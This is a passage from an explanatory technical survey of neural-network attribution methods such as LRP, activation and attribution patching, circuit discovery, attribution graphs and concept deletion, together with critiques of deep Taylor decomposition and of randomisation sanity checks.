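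The hidden units match exactly because the output is a weighted sum of them, so removing one removes precisely its contribution. The first input does not match. As x₁ falls from 2 to 0.5, its effects through h₁ and h₂ cancel and the output stays at 5. At 0.5, h₂ reaches zero, so below that point nothing offsets the loss through h₁ and the output drops to 4.

No LRP rule that conserves the score could fix this. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 1 and removing x₂ lowers it by 5, so the two effects add up to 6, while the output is only 5. Dividing a score and predicting the effect of a removal are therefore different tasks, and a method can do one well and the other badly.

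### Activation patching and its shortcuts

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value. Activation patching takes the replacement from a second input instead. Suppose a language model reads "Then, Ben and Anna went to the shop. Ben gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna". A second prompt swaps the two people's roles, so that the right answer is "Ben". The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then runs it on the first again with one component's activation copied from the second. The effect of the component n is

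effect = L(first prompt, with n copied from the second) − L(first prompt)

where L is the score for "Anna" minus the score for "Ben". A large fall suggests that the component carries information about who receives the book.

Every component needs its own run, which is slow for a model with many thousands of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

estimate = (a₂ − a₁) · gradient of L

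Here a₁ and a₂ are the component's activations on the two prompts. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. But a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. In the small network, the gradient for x₁ is 0, so the estimated effect of changing x₁ from 2 to 0 is also 0, while the true effect is −1.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues keep this formula in relevance patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP, which is the component's relevance divided by its activation. This takes the same amount of computation. It would not change the result in the small network, because LRP's basic rule gives the gradient as the coefficient. In a transformer, the coefficient differs from the gradient because LRP uses other rules for normalisation layers and activation functions.

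They compared both shortcuts with real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Ben and Anna, in eight language models. They looked at three places: the outputs of attention layers, the outputs of MLP blocks (the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention) and the residual stream, a running total to which every block adds its output. These are some of the correlations with the true effects, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second:

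| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |

For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching was practically useless, while relevance patching nearly reproduced the pattern of true effects. The GPT-2 models have no multiplicative gates, and the researchers did not hold attention weights constant in these tests, so the whole improvement came from the rules for normalisation and activation functions. The improvement was usually smaller for attention outputs, and in GPT-2 Small the estimates for them got slightly worse. Correlations were much weaker in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. A high correlation shows that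 the estimates rise and fall with the true effects, but their sizes could still be wrong.

### When the shortcuts fail

Integrated gradients, an older method, averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. In the small network, the gradient for x₁ is 2 while x₁ is below 0.5 and 0 above it, so its average between 0 and 2 is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of −2 gives the true effect of −1. But each point requires another backward pass, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used ten points when they searched Pythia-70M for the units that match verbs to subjects. With a single backward pass, relevance patching found sets of learned features that preserved about as much of the model's performance as those found by integrated gradients, and it did somewhat better when the units were neurons.

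Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in attribution patching to the way the rest of the network responds to a change. The component's own activation function matters much less. When they corrected the estimates using only the curvature of that function, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than no correction. Their own method uses the curvature of the whole network:

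corrected estimate = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in the activation, g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. This takes one more backward pass. If the change is large, the correction can overshoot, so they also divide the change into several steps and apply the formula at each.

They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. For prompts like the one about Ben and Anna, the error in GPT-2 fell from 18% to 12% with one step and to 3% with five. In Pythia-410M, one step raised it from 22% to 47%, and five steps brought it down to 18%. For prompts about facts in Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced it only from 53% to 49%. The small network shows why one step may not help. ReLU bends at a single point and is straight everywhere else, so its curvature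 at x₁ = 2 is zero and the one-step correction adds nothing. Five steps give −0.8, close to the true −1.

Errors of this size can change which parts of the model an explanation includes. One of GPT-2's attention heads (the parallel attention calculations within a layer) responds to repeated words and had the seventh-largest true effect. Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 would have left it out. The correction moved it up to 12th.

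A second-order term that is large relative to the original estimate also indicates that the estimate is unreliable. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on this ratio flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%, though nearly two-thirds of the flagged components had smaller errors. A researcher can then run the real intervention on the flagged components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) proposes running a few real interventions to learn how the estimates tend to err, then using the results to correct the estimates for other components or prompts.

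### From single units to circuits

Testing units one at a time can miss what they do together. In the small network, removing x₁ costs 1 and removing x₂ costs 5, but removing both also costs only 5. Researchers therefore also look for a circuit, a small set of units that can do a task on its own. They keep the circuit, replace every other unit's activation with its average over many prompts, and compute

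faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m is a measure of performance, such as the score for "are" minus the score for "is", and "nothing" means that every unit has its average activation. A value near 1 means that the circuit preserves the model's performance. They also apply the formula to everything outside the circuit, and a result near 0 means that the circuit leaves out little that matters.

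Faithfulness can exceed 1. If zero replaces the average in the small network, a circuit containing only h₁ outputs 8, while the whole network outputs 5, so its faithfulness is 1.6. The circuit scores higher than the full network because it leaves out a unit that counts against the answer, and a good explanation should include that unit.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used relevance patching to choose neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. On the task of matching verbs to subjects, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both measures, so the circuit was about as small as one built from sparse autoencoder features. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had needed far more neurons in the much smaller Pythia-70M. Arora and colleagues explain that earlier comparisons usually measured the output of an MLP block, after the block had mixed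 its neurons together. Measuring the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. If this holds for other tasks, researchers can often avoid autoencoders and the reconstruction errors they bring.

They also examined how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Relevance patching selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state. These results are good evidence for the labels, but the researchers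 picked the neurons by hand and chose a separate factor for each group, so the test doesn't establish what the other 234 neurons contribute.

*Matryoshka attribution* skips the estimate and learns to rank components directly from interventions. Every component starts with the same score. At each training step, the method picks a random number k, mostly preserves the k components with the highest scores, and moves the others towards their activations on a different prompt. It then adjusts the scores to keep the model's original answer. Because k varies, the ranking has to work for both small and large circuits. On a public benchmark for finding circuits, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95.

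The gap is less informative than it looks because the benchmark averages faithfulness, which has no upper limit, over circuits of different sizes. Large circuits dominate this average, and the method's developers point out that even a random ranking gets about 0.25. They added a measure that rewards small circuits that still give the right answer. On that measure, their method outperformed integrated gradients for some kinds of unit and was slightly behind for others. Unlike LRP, a ranking does not show what share of the score each component contributed.

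### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features affect one another as the model produces an answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes the usual form. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features in each layer and the candidates for the next token, and each arrow is weighted by how much one node contributes to another. Researchers compute these weights on a replacement model, which has transcoders in place of the MLP blocks. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate the block's computation instead of reconstructing its activations.

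A graph may describe the replacement model accurately without accurately describing the original. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds such graphs for an image generator, points out that conservation shows only that a graph is internally consistent. It therefore removes each of a graph's 30 most influential features in turn from the original generator and compares the changes in the other 29 with the graph's predictions.

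Many checks are simpler. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers showed a model a picture of Mars, suppressed its Mars features and activated Earth features. The later features and the answer changed to ones related to Earth. This shows that the features influence the answer, but it doesn't test the weights on the arrows.

To switch off one learned feature, a researcher encodes the activation with the autoencoder, sets the feature to zero, and decodes the result back into an activation for the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares this run with one in which the autoencoder reconstructs the activation unedited. Otherwise, the autoencoder's reconstruction error would look like an effect of the feature.

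Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found a problem with attribution graphs that use TopK autoencoders. A TopK autoencoder gives every feature a raw score, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. Suppose it keeps two features, and three features have raw scores of 5, 3 and 2.9. Zeroing a feature in the previous layer lowers the second score to 2.8. The third feature then replaces the second, so the second feature's activation drops from 3 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9. The usual graph holds the selection fixed, so it predicts only that the second feature's activation will fall from 3 to 2.8.

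On five public pairs of autoencoders, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every raw score and then selects again. For one pair in Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. The usual graph's error was only 0.075 for an autoencoder that keeps every positive score.

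Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the output. Li put each graph's predicted activations into the model and measured how well they reproduced the intervention's effect on its choice between two verb forms. The average error was 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, worse than the 0.237 from assuming no effect. When one feature replaces another, the rebuilt activation changes more than the model's own activation, because in the model the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild also changes and cancels the excess. Much of the switching therefore seems to come from how the autoencoder describes the activations rather than from the model's computation, at least for this task in one small model.

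Running the real interventions was also faster, taking 2.9 milliseconds for all 48 at one position on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 10.3 for the margin graph. Li recommends running the interventions when a researcher needs only the changed activations.

### Removing concepts from image models

Researchers who explain image models test concepts in a similar way. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues adapted CRP, as L-CRP, to models that outline or locate objects in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022). They treated each channel as a concept and ranked the channels in a layer by relevance. In concept deletion, which they call flipping, they set channels to zero, starting with the most relevant, and measured how quickly the model's score fell. In concept insertion, they started with every channel at zero and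 restored the most relevant first. If the ranking is good, the score should fall quickly in the first test and recover quickly in the second.

These are the deletion scores for 100 predictions, averaged over several layers of each model. Higher is better, and the first two models outline objects while the other two locate them:

| Ranking by | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
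| Epsilon rule | 4.32 | 3.24 | 2.39 | 1.45 |
| Gamma rule | 4.90 | 2.78 | 2.02 | 1.34 |
| Positive-only rule | 4.57 | 2.52 | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| Gradient | 4.81 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| Largest activation | 3.03 | 2.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 |

Every form of relevance beat activation, which supports the argument behind CRP that a strongly active channel may not matter to the prediction. The case for LRP over a plain gradient is weaker, since the gradient came first for DeepLabV3+ and close to first for UNet, and scored best on the insertion test for both. Dreyer and colleagues prefer the gamma rule as a compromise because its explanations are less noisy and concentrate relevance in fewer channels. Even so, a person would have to study 18% to 42% of a layer's channels to account for 80% of the relevance.

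Deletion can also test whether a model relies on a particular concept it is suspected of using. L-CRP showed that YOLOv6 used channels for dog features when it detected frisbees. Setting these channels to zero lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in pictures that contained a dog and had little effect in pictures without one. In one picture, painting over the dog made the model miss the frisbee altogether. This effect is much stronger, but it can't be attributed to those few channels alone because painting over the dog changes everything the model can detect there.

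Deleting channels for people lowered the score for surfboards more than deleting channels for surfboards lowered the score for people. This may be because 97% of the training pictures with a surfboard also contained a person, but only 5% of those with a person contained a surfboard.

*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses predictions to find concepts as well as to test them. It builds on methods that approximate the activations for one class as sums of about 25 patterns, each of which serves as a concept. Those methods minimize only the difference between the original and rebuilt activations, but even a small error can change the prediction if it lies in a direction the classifier is sensitive to. When CRAFT, one of these methods, rebuilt the activations for test pictures of trains, the network's accuracy on them fell from 100% to 40%. FACE also penalizes any difference between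 the predictions from the original and rebuilt activations.

This can change the explanation. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept was the head, while FACE's was the fur on the body. In a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, FACE scored 0.891 for concept deletion and 0.969 for insertion, compared with 0.752 and 0.932 for CRAFT. Part of this advantage is built in, because the insertion test gives higher scores to concepts that restore the classifier's predictions, which FACE trains its concepts to do. Bhusal and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and did not study whether people find FACE's concepts easier to understand.

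### States that the network never meets

Intervening on a unit can put the network in a state that no real input produces. Suppose the small network's inputs are pixel brightnesses, which can't be negative. Then h₁, which is x₁ + 2x₂, can be zero only if both inputs are zero, which makes h₂ zero too. Setting h₁ to zero while h₂ stays at 3 therefore creates an impossible combination.

This does no harm so far, but suppose the network has a third unit, h₃ = ReLU(h₂ − 2h₁), which the output subtracts. No image makes h₂ larger than 2h₁, so h₃ is always zero. When a researcher sets h₁ to zero, h₃ becomes 3 and the output falls from 5 to −6. The measured effect of h₁ is therefore 11, but 3 of that comes from h₃, which plays no part in the prediction for any real image. LRP still gives h₁ a relevance of 8, which arguably better describes how the network computed its output for the original image.

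Using an average or a value from another input helps, but the resulting combination of values may still be unnatural. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example. If a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), outside the disc. They found departures from natural states with three common kinds of intervention. They call a departure harmless if it has no effect on the rest of the network, and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway like h₃.

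Researchers can't easily establish how often this misleads them, because nobody knows all the pathways in a real model. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so switching them off showed which interventions had succeeded only because of them. Measuring how far an altered activation lay from natural ones detected these cases poorly. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", two common distance measures did worse than guessing. A better test restricted the later neurons to their usual ranges and checked whether the result still held. It worked when the planted pathway pushed neurons outside those ranges, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

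In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention on a verb-agreement task. In that intervention, an optimiser searched for a direction in the activations that would change the answer, excluding the directions most likely to carry the relevant information. Ordinary patching looks fairly safe on this evidence, although the test can miss unusual combinations of neuron values. Searches that optimise for the expected answer need more caution.

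*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance. The set may include only changes that training prepared the model for, and any edit to a concept must stay within the range of values already observed. By this standard, setting channels to zero in an ordinary image classifier would be a fair test only if the classifier had been trained to cope with missing channels.

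## Is the theory behind relevance propagation sound?

Conservation fixes the total relevance in each layer, but not how that total is divided among the units. In 2015, five of the researchers who had developed LRP acknowledged that they had chosen their rules mainly by trial and error. Montavon, Bach and colleagues set out to derive the rules mathematically instead in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015).

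### From a root point to a rule

A Taylor expansion estimates a function from its value and slopes at a nearby point. To explain a score f(x), a researcher looks for a root point x̃, which is an input similar to x with a score of zero. If the score measures evidence for a building, the root might be the same photograph with the building blurred. The first-order terms then give

f(x) ≈ Σ (slope for input i at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

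and each term is the relevance of one pixel. For a whole network, however, finding a suitable root takes a slow search that may fail. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands the relevance of each unit separately, where roots are easy to find, and passes the terms down to the layer below.

The choice of root determines the rule. In the small network from the earlier sections, h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) equals 3 when the inputs are 2 and 1. Suppose its relevance is also 3. Every point where 2x₁ = x₂ is a root, and these four give four different rules:

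| Root (x₁, x₂) | How to reach it from (2, 1) | x₁ gets | x₂ gets | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 1.6) | Go to the nearest root | 2.4 | 0.6 | Squared weights |
| (0.5, 1) | Lower only the input with a positive weight | 3 | 0 | Positive only |
| (0.29, 0.57) | Shrink both, x₁ by twice the proportion | 3.43 | −0.43 | Gamma (γ = 1) |
| (0, 0) | Set both to zero | 4 | −1 | Basic |

In the first row, for example, x₁ falls by 1.2 and its slope is 2, so it gets 2.4.

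Montavon and colleagues chose roots that are possible inputs to the layer. For h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂, the nearest root is (1.2, −0.6), which is impossible if the inputs are pixel brightnesses or ReLU activations. The root for the positive-only rule has no negative values, so they used that rule in every layer except the first, where a similar rule accounts for the lowest and highest possible pixel values. They tested the approach on a network that had to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Most of the relevance fell on the target digit, as it did with the simpler methods they tried, but the deep Taylor heatmaps covered the digit more completely.

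In deeper networks, the derivation also assumes that each unit's relevance equals its activation times a positive factor that hardly changes with the unit's inputs. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) object in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* that relevance equals activation only in the last layer. Their objection overlooks the factor, but the factor is not always positive. In the small network, h₂ counts against the output. Under the basic rule, it has an activation of 3 and a relevance of −3, so its factor is −1 and the theory does not cover even this network.

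### Roots outside the valid region

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) raise a more basic problem in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. A ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space, but its slopes can jump at the borders between regions. The Taylor expansion is therefore exact only if the root and the input lie in the same region.

The small network shows how badly it can fail otherwise. When x₂ is 1, the slope of the output with respect to x₁ is 2 below x₁ = 0.5 and 0 above it. If we expand around x₁ = 0.25, the slope of 2 assigns x₁ a relevance of 2 × 1.75 = 3.5. But the output is 4.5 at that point and 5 at the original input, a difference of only 0.5.

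Sixt and Landgraf proved that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the valid region. Each layer's root must still lie where the rest of the network, up to the output, has the same slopes. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so in a deep network a valid root may have to be extremely close to the input. This weakens one of the original reasons for working layer by layer, which was to avoid roots that differ only imperceptibly from the image.

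The usual rules don't ensure that their roots stay inside the region. Sixt and Landgraf computed the roots explicitly for 1,000 random inputs to a network with three layers of ten units. If a root lies in the input's region, the network must have the same gradient at both points. Every rule they tested produced some roots where the gradient differed. Some roots also left the network's output unchanged, so they could not explain that output. These results disprove a guarantee that roots stay inside the region, but a test on a small network with random weights doesn't show how large the resulting errors are in a trained classifier.

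### Too little freedom or too much

Suppose a researcher does stay inside the region and keeps the same root when the input changes slightly. Sixt and Landgraf proved that the whole procedure then reduces to

relevance of input i = (slope for input i) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

plus whatever relevance remains at the root itself. If the root is zero and has no relevance, this is gradient times input.

In the small network, that gives 0 and 5, the same relevances as the basic rule. The derivation therefore leads back to the gradient, whose noisiness was one reason for developing an alternative.

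The result is different if the root moves with the input, as it does under the positive-only rule. That rule's root for h₂ is (0.5, 1), but if x₂ rises to 1.2, the root becomes (0.6, 1.2). The next layer down receives the full slope if the root stays fixed and nothing if the root moves exactly as the input does, because what it receives depends on how the distance between input and root changes. The theory doesn't limit how the root can move, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of roots could justify any explanation.

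The Shapley value is the only way of dividing a prediction among inputs that satisfies a short list of stated requirements, but Deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable list. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function would remove the borders between regions, but each layer would then add a higher order of derivative, and nobody knows how these derivatives behave in long chains.

This objection doesn't prove that any particular rule is wrong, and researchers use only a few of the rules that some choice of roots could produce. But it does mean that deriving a rule from deep Taylor decomposition gives little reason to trust it over another. LRP's developers come close to conceding this in a 2019 overview, quoted by Sixt and Landgraf, where they advise researchers to ask users which kind of explanation they find easiest to understand.

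### Why positive-only rules lose the class

Two years earlier, in *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) had found a failure that doesn't depend on how the rules are derived. Passing relevance down a layer means multiplying it by a table of shares, or matrix. Under the positive-only rule, every share is zero or more. In the small network, h₁ passes half of its relevance to each input and h₂ passes all of its relevance to x₁.

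Suppose a deeper network with two units per layer divided relevance in this way at every layer. The table follows two explanations, one that starts with all the relevance on the first unit and one that starts with all of it on the second:

| Layers passed | Starting from the first unit | Starting from the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| 1 | 50%, 50% | 100%, 0% |
| 2 | 75%, 25% | 50%, 50% |
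| 5 | 66%, 34% | 69%, 31% |
| 10 | 67%, 33% | 67%, 33% |

After ten layers, the two explanations are practically the same, although they started from opposite points, because each round of averaging with non-negative shares brings them closer together. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, long products of non-negative matrices approach rank one, meaning that they turn every starting point into a multiple of one fixed pattern. Heatmaps are usually rescaled before viewing, which hides the multiple as well. The last layers, which decide between the classes, can then barely affect the heatmap.

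They showed the effect on VGG-16 by using the positive-only rule to explain the "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" scores for a single picture. The two heatmaps looked identical. Gu and colleagues had already noticed that LRP gave nearly the same heatmap for an image's top three classes, and even for ten random classes, in three well-known classifiers. They attributed this to the pattern of active units, which doesn't depend on the class being explained. That can't be the whole reason, because the basic rule uses the same pattern and its heatmaps do change with the class.

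To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues twice replaced the relevance in a late layer with random numbers and traced both versions back to the input. If the results point in the same direction, their cosine similarity is 1. Under the positive-only rule, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in a network with only six layers.

The basic rule avoided the problem because, in networks of this kind, it is the same as gradient times input, and negative shares keep the results distinct. DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each activation with its value on a reference input, avoided it by letting positive and negative relevance affect each other.

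Keeping some negative relevance does not always prevent explanations from converging. The αβ rule multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, with α − β = 1. Explanations still converged with the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. Raising the values to α = 5 and β = 4 reduced the convergence in VGG-16 but less so in ResNet-50, and large values generally gave noisy heatmaps.

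A more practical remedy is to use the basic rule in the final, fully connected layers and a positive-only or αβ rule in the convolutional layers below. On VGG-16, this makes the heatmap respond to the class again, but only coarsely. The upper layers can brighten one region of the image and darken another, but the details within each region stay the same. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a grid of 7 by 7 positions, so the explanations still converged across the whole image.

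### Subtracting a second heatmap

Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP, which removes what the explanations of different classes have in common. To explain "zebra", the method computes an ordinary heatmap for "zebra" and a second one for "not zebra". For the second heatmap, it either spreads the zebra score evenly over the other classes or reverses the signs of the zebra weights in the last layer. It then subtracts the second from the first and keeps only the positive values.

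This produces different pictures for different classes, but Sixt and colleagues argue that it magnifies what little information remains instead of preventing the loss. In the example with two units per layer, subtracting one explanation from the other leaves a difference of about 3 percentage points per unit after five layers and 0.1 points after ten. Rescaling can make such a difference look striking in a heatmap, even though nearly all the relevance has cancelled out.

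### What randomisation tests measure

Sixt and colleagues also used a test that Adebayo and colleagues had introduced in 2018. It replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down, and compares the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that hardly changes can't be explaining what the network learned, and several versions of LRP did badly on this test.

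Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), most of whom had worked on LRP, defend it against this test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They first blurred the image patches that each method rated most relevant, and found that several LRP variants identified the patches that mattered to the score better than gradient methods did. The randomisation test had ranked the gradient methods above those LRP variants.

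Part of the reason is that noisy heatmaps score well on the test. It usually measures how similar the two heatmaps are in structure, and Binder and colleagues proved that this similarity is very low when the heatmaps vary independently. A method that drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so gradient methods have an unearned advantage.

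The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can make the lake relevant, whether its weights are trained or random. Large activations also tend to stay influential. According to a theorem in the paper, if two groups contain the same number of activations but those in one group are ten times as large, random weights give the smaller activations the greater contribution only about 3% of the time. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising one late layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should also stay similar.

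Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a heatmap at all, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass. This is convincing, but it doesn't answer the finding about the cat and the spaniel, because both heatmaps came from the same trained network. It doesn't answer the test with random relevance either, since that test didn't alter any weights.

A newer version of the randomisation test helps to explain the disagreement. *Playing the network backward* treats the backward pass as a large set of weighted paths from the output to the pixels. A heatmap shows only the sum of the paths that end at each pixel, so very different sets of paths can produce similar heatmaps. When the researchers randomised the layers of a vision transformer, the paths soon differed from the originals about as much as those of a completely random network. But the heatmaps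 from the αβ rule (α = 2, β = 1) kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of all the methods tested. The calculation did depend on the learned weights, but the heatmaps showed too little of that dependence.

On VGG-16, heatmaps from the epsilon rule also kept a correlation of 0.341. That rule stays close to gradient times input when ε is small, so convergence to rank one probably doesn't explain the correlation. This supports Binder and colleagues' view that some similarity is normal.

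### Questions with known answers

Explanations are hard to check because usually nobody knows which pixels a network used. In *CLEVR-XAI* (2022), Arras, Osman and Samek tested explanations on questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects. The correct answer depends on particular objects whose outlines are known, so the relevance should fall on those objects. The positive-only rule did especially well, and they suggested that the convergence problem might become serious only in networks with very many layers.

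Sixt and Landgraf tried to reproduce this. They trained the same type of network, which reached 93.5% accuracy, close to the original 93.3%. They compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere". The heatmaps did not visibly change. When they kept the picture but asked a different question, the heatmaps highlighted other objects.

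They traced this to the network's design. The network divides the picture into an 8 by 8 grid and attaches an encoding of the question to every pair of grid positions, so the question enters well below the last layers. Because the network learns to process the question and the picture together, positions that match the question become more active, and the positive-only rule highlights them whatever the answer is.

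Some similarity between the heatmaps is reasonable, since the answers "cube" and "sphere" both depend on the same object. But an explanation of "cube" should also show that a sphere's outline counts against that answer, which the positive-only rule can't do. The original result is good evidence that the rule can locate the object a question is about, but much weaker evidence that the heatmap explains the answer, because the heatmap would stay nearly the same if someone retrained the last layers to call every sphere a cube.

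### How far the objections reach CRP

CRP uses LRP twice, and the convergence problem affects each use differently. The ranking of channels depends on the rules applied between the output and the chosen layer. If those rules keep only positive contributions, the channels for two bird species could receive almost the same relevance, and it would be hard to explain with CRP why the network chose one species over the other. Using the basic or epsilon rule in the upper layers largely avoids this. Choosing a layer near the output rather than an early one also reduces the risk, because the relevance passes through fewer matrices to reach it.

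The heatmap for a single channel depends on the rules used below that layer. With a positive-only rule, two channels that are active in the same place may get similar heatmaps even if one detects colour and the other shape. Channels active in different places can still have different heatmaps, because convolution passes relevance from each position only to its own neighbourhood. Heatmaps can therefore separate a spot on the head from one on the tail, but example images are needed to show which property of the spot a channel responds to.

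The deletion tests on L-CRP are somewhat reassuring about the rankings, because even the positive-only rule outperformed activation in them. Researchers can also check their own explanations with little effort by running CRP for the network's second choice and seeing whether the ranking changes.

The objections to deep Taylor decomposition affect CRP only indirectly. They remove a theoretical argument for the LRP rules that CRP uses, but CRP's masks work with any LRP rule, however it was derived.

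### How far they reach the rules for transformers

Most propagation rules used for transformers avoid convergence to rank one. In language models, researchers generally apply the basic or epsilon rule to linear layers, which keeps negative contributions, and treat normalisation statistics as constants. This gives a result close to gradient times input for a simplified version of the network. It is less clear that the rules used for image transformers avoid convergence, because they often include the gamma rule, which approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows. The theorem doesn't cover the gamma rule at ordinary settings, but the results for the αβ rule suggest that a few small negative shares may not prevent convergence.

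Some papers still use deep Taylor decomposition to justify LRP rules. Allouche and Keshet present it as the usual way to derive them, and AttnLRP derives its rules for attention from it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues instead say that rules for transformers typically come from analysing gradients. This is a more modest basis, and it makes explicit how close the rules are to gradient times input.

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, found a different flaw, in AttnLRP's equal split of relevance between two multiplied activations. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. The split depends on which two it multiplies first:

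| Order of multiplication | 2 gets | 3 gets | 4 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Both networks compute the same function, and setting any factor to zero removes the full 24 in either one. Achtibat and colleagues justified the equal split with the Shapley value. That justification holds for a single multiplication but not for successive ones, because the Shapley value gives each of the three factors 8 when the baseline is zero.

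You et al. then trained a simple attention network without a softmax on handwritten digits and ran it with its multiplications in two different orders. The outputs were the same, but AttnLRP's relevances correlated at only 0.79 between the two versions. In a real transformer, the multiplications can't be reordered this way because the softmax comes between them. The experiment shows a weakness in the rule, but not how much it distorts explanations of real models.

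They also used the language model BERT to compare each word's relevance with the effect of removing only that word from a film review. On short reviews, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, which holds attention weights constant. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.26. The researchers attribute part of the error to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on a first-order expansion and can miss the large effect of removing a word. But as the small network showed, a poor match with the effects of removal doesn't prove that the division of relevance is wrong. When they removed words cumulatively in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews and CP-LRP on the long ones.

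Other recent work has found relevance that earlier rules left out. Arras and colleagues point out that early versions of LRP for transformers applied their rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the MLP blocks. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found that existing rules ignored positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents word order. This breaks conservation, because some of the score depends on a word's position. They treat each input as a pair of token and position, and propose rules that give relevance to both.

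A new theory may eventually replace deep Taylor decomposition. *Playing the network backward* derives the whole αβ family from a game in which two players choose routes backwards through the network, whereas Montavon and colleagues covered just the positive-only case. But the paper acknowledges that a network doesn't determine a single game, and that other games may give other insights. The theory therefore explains what the rules compute but doesn't settle which one a researcher should use.

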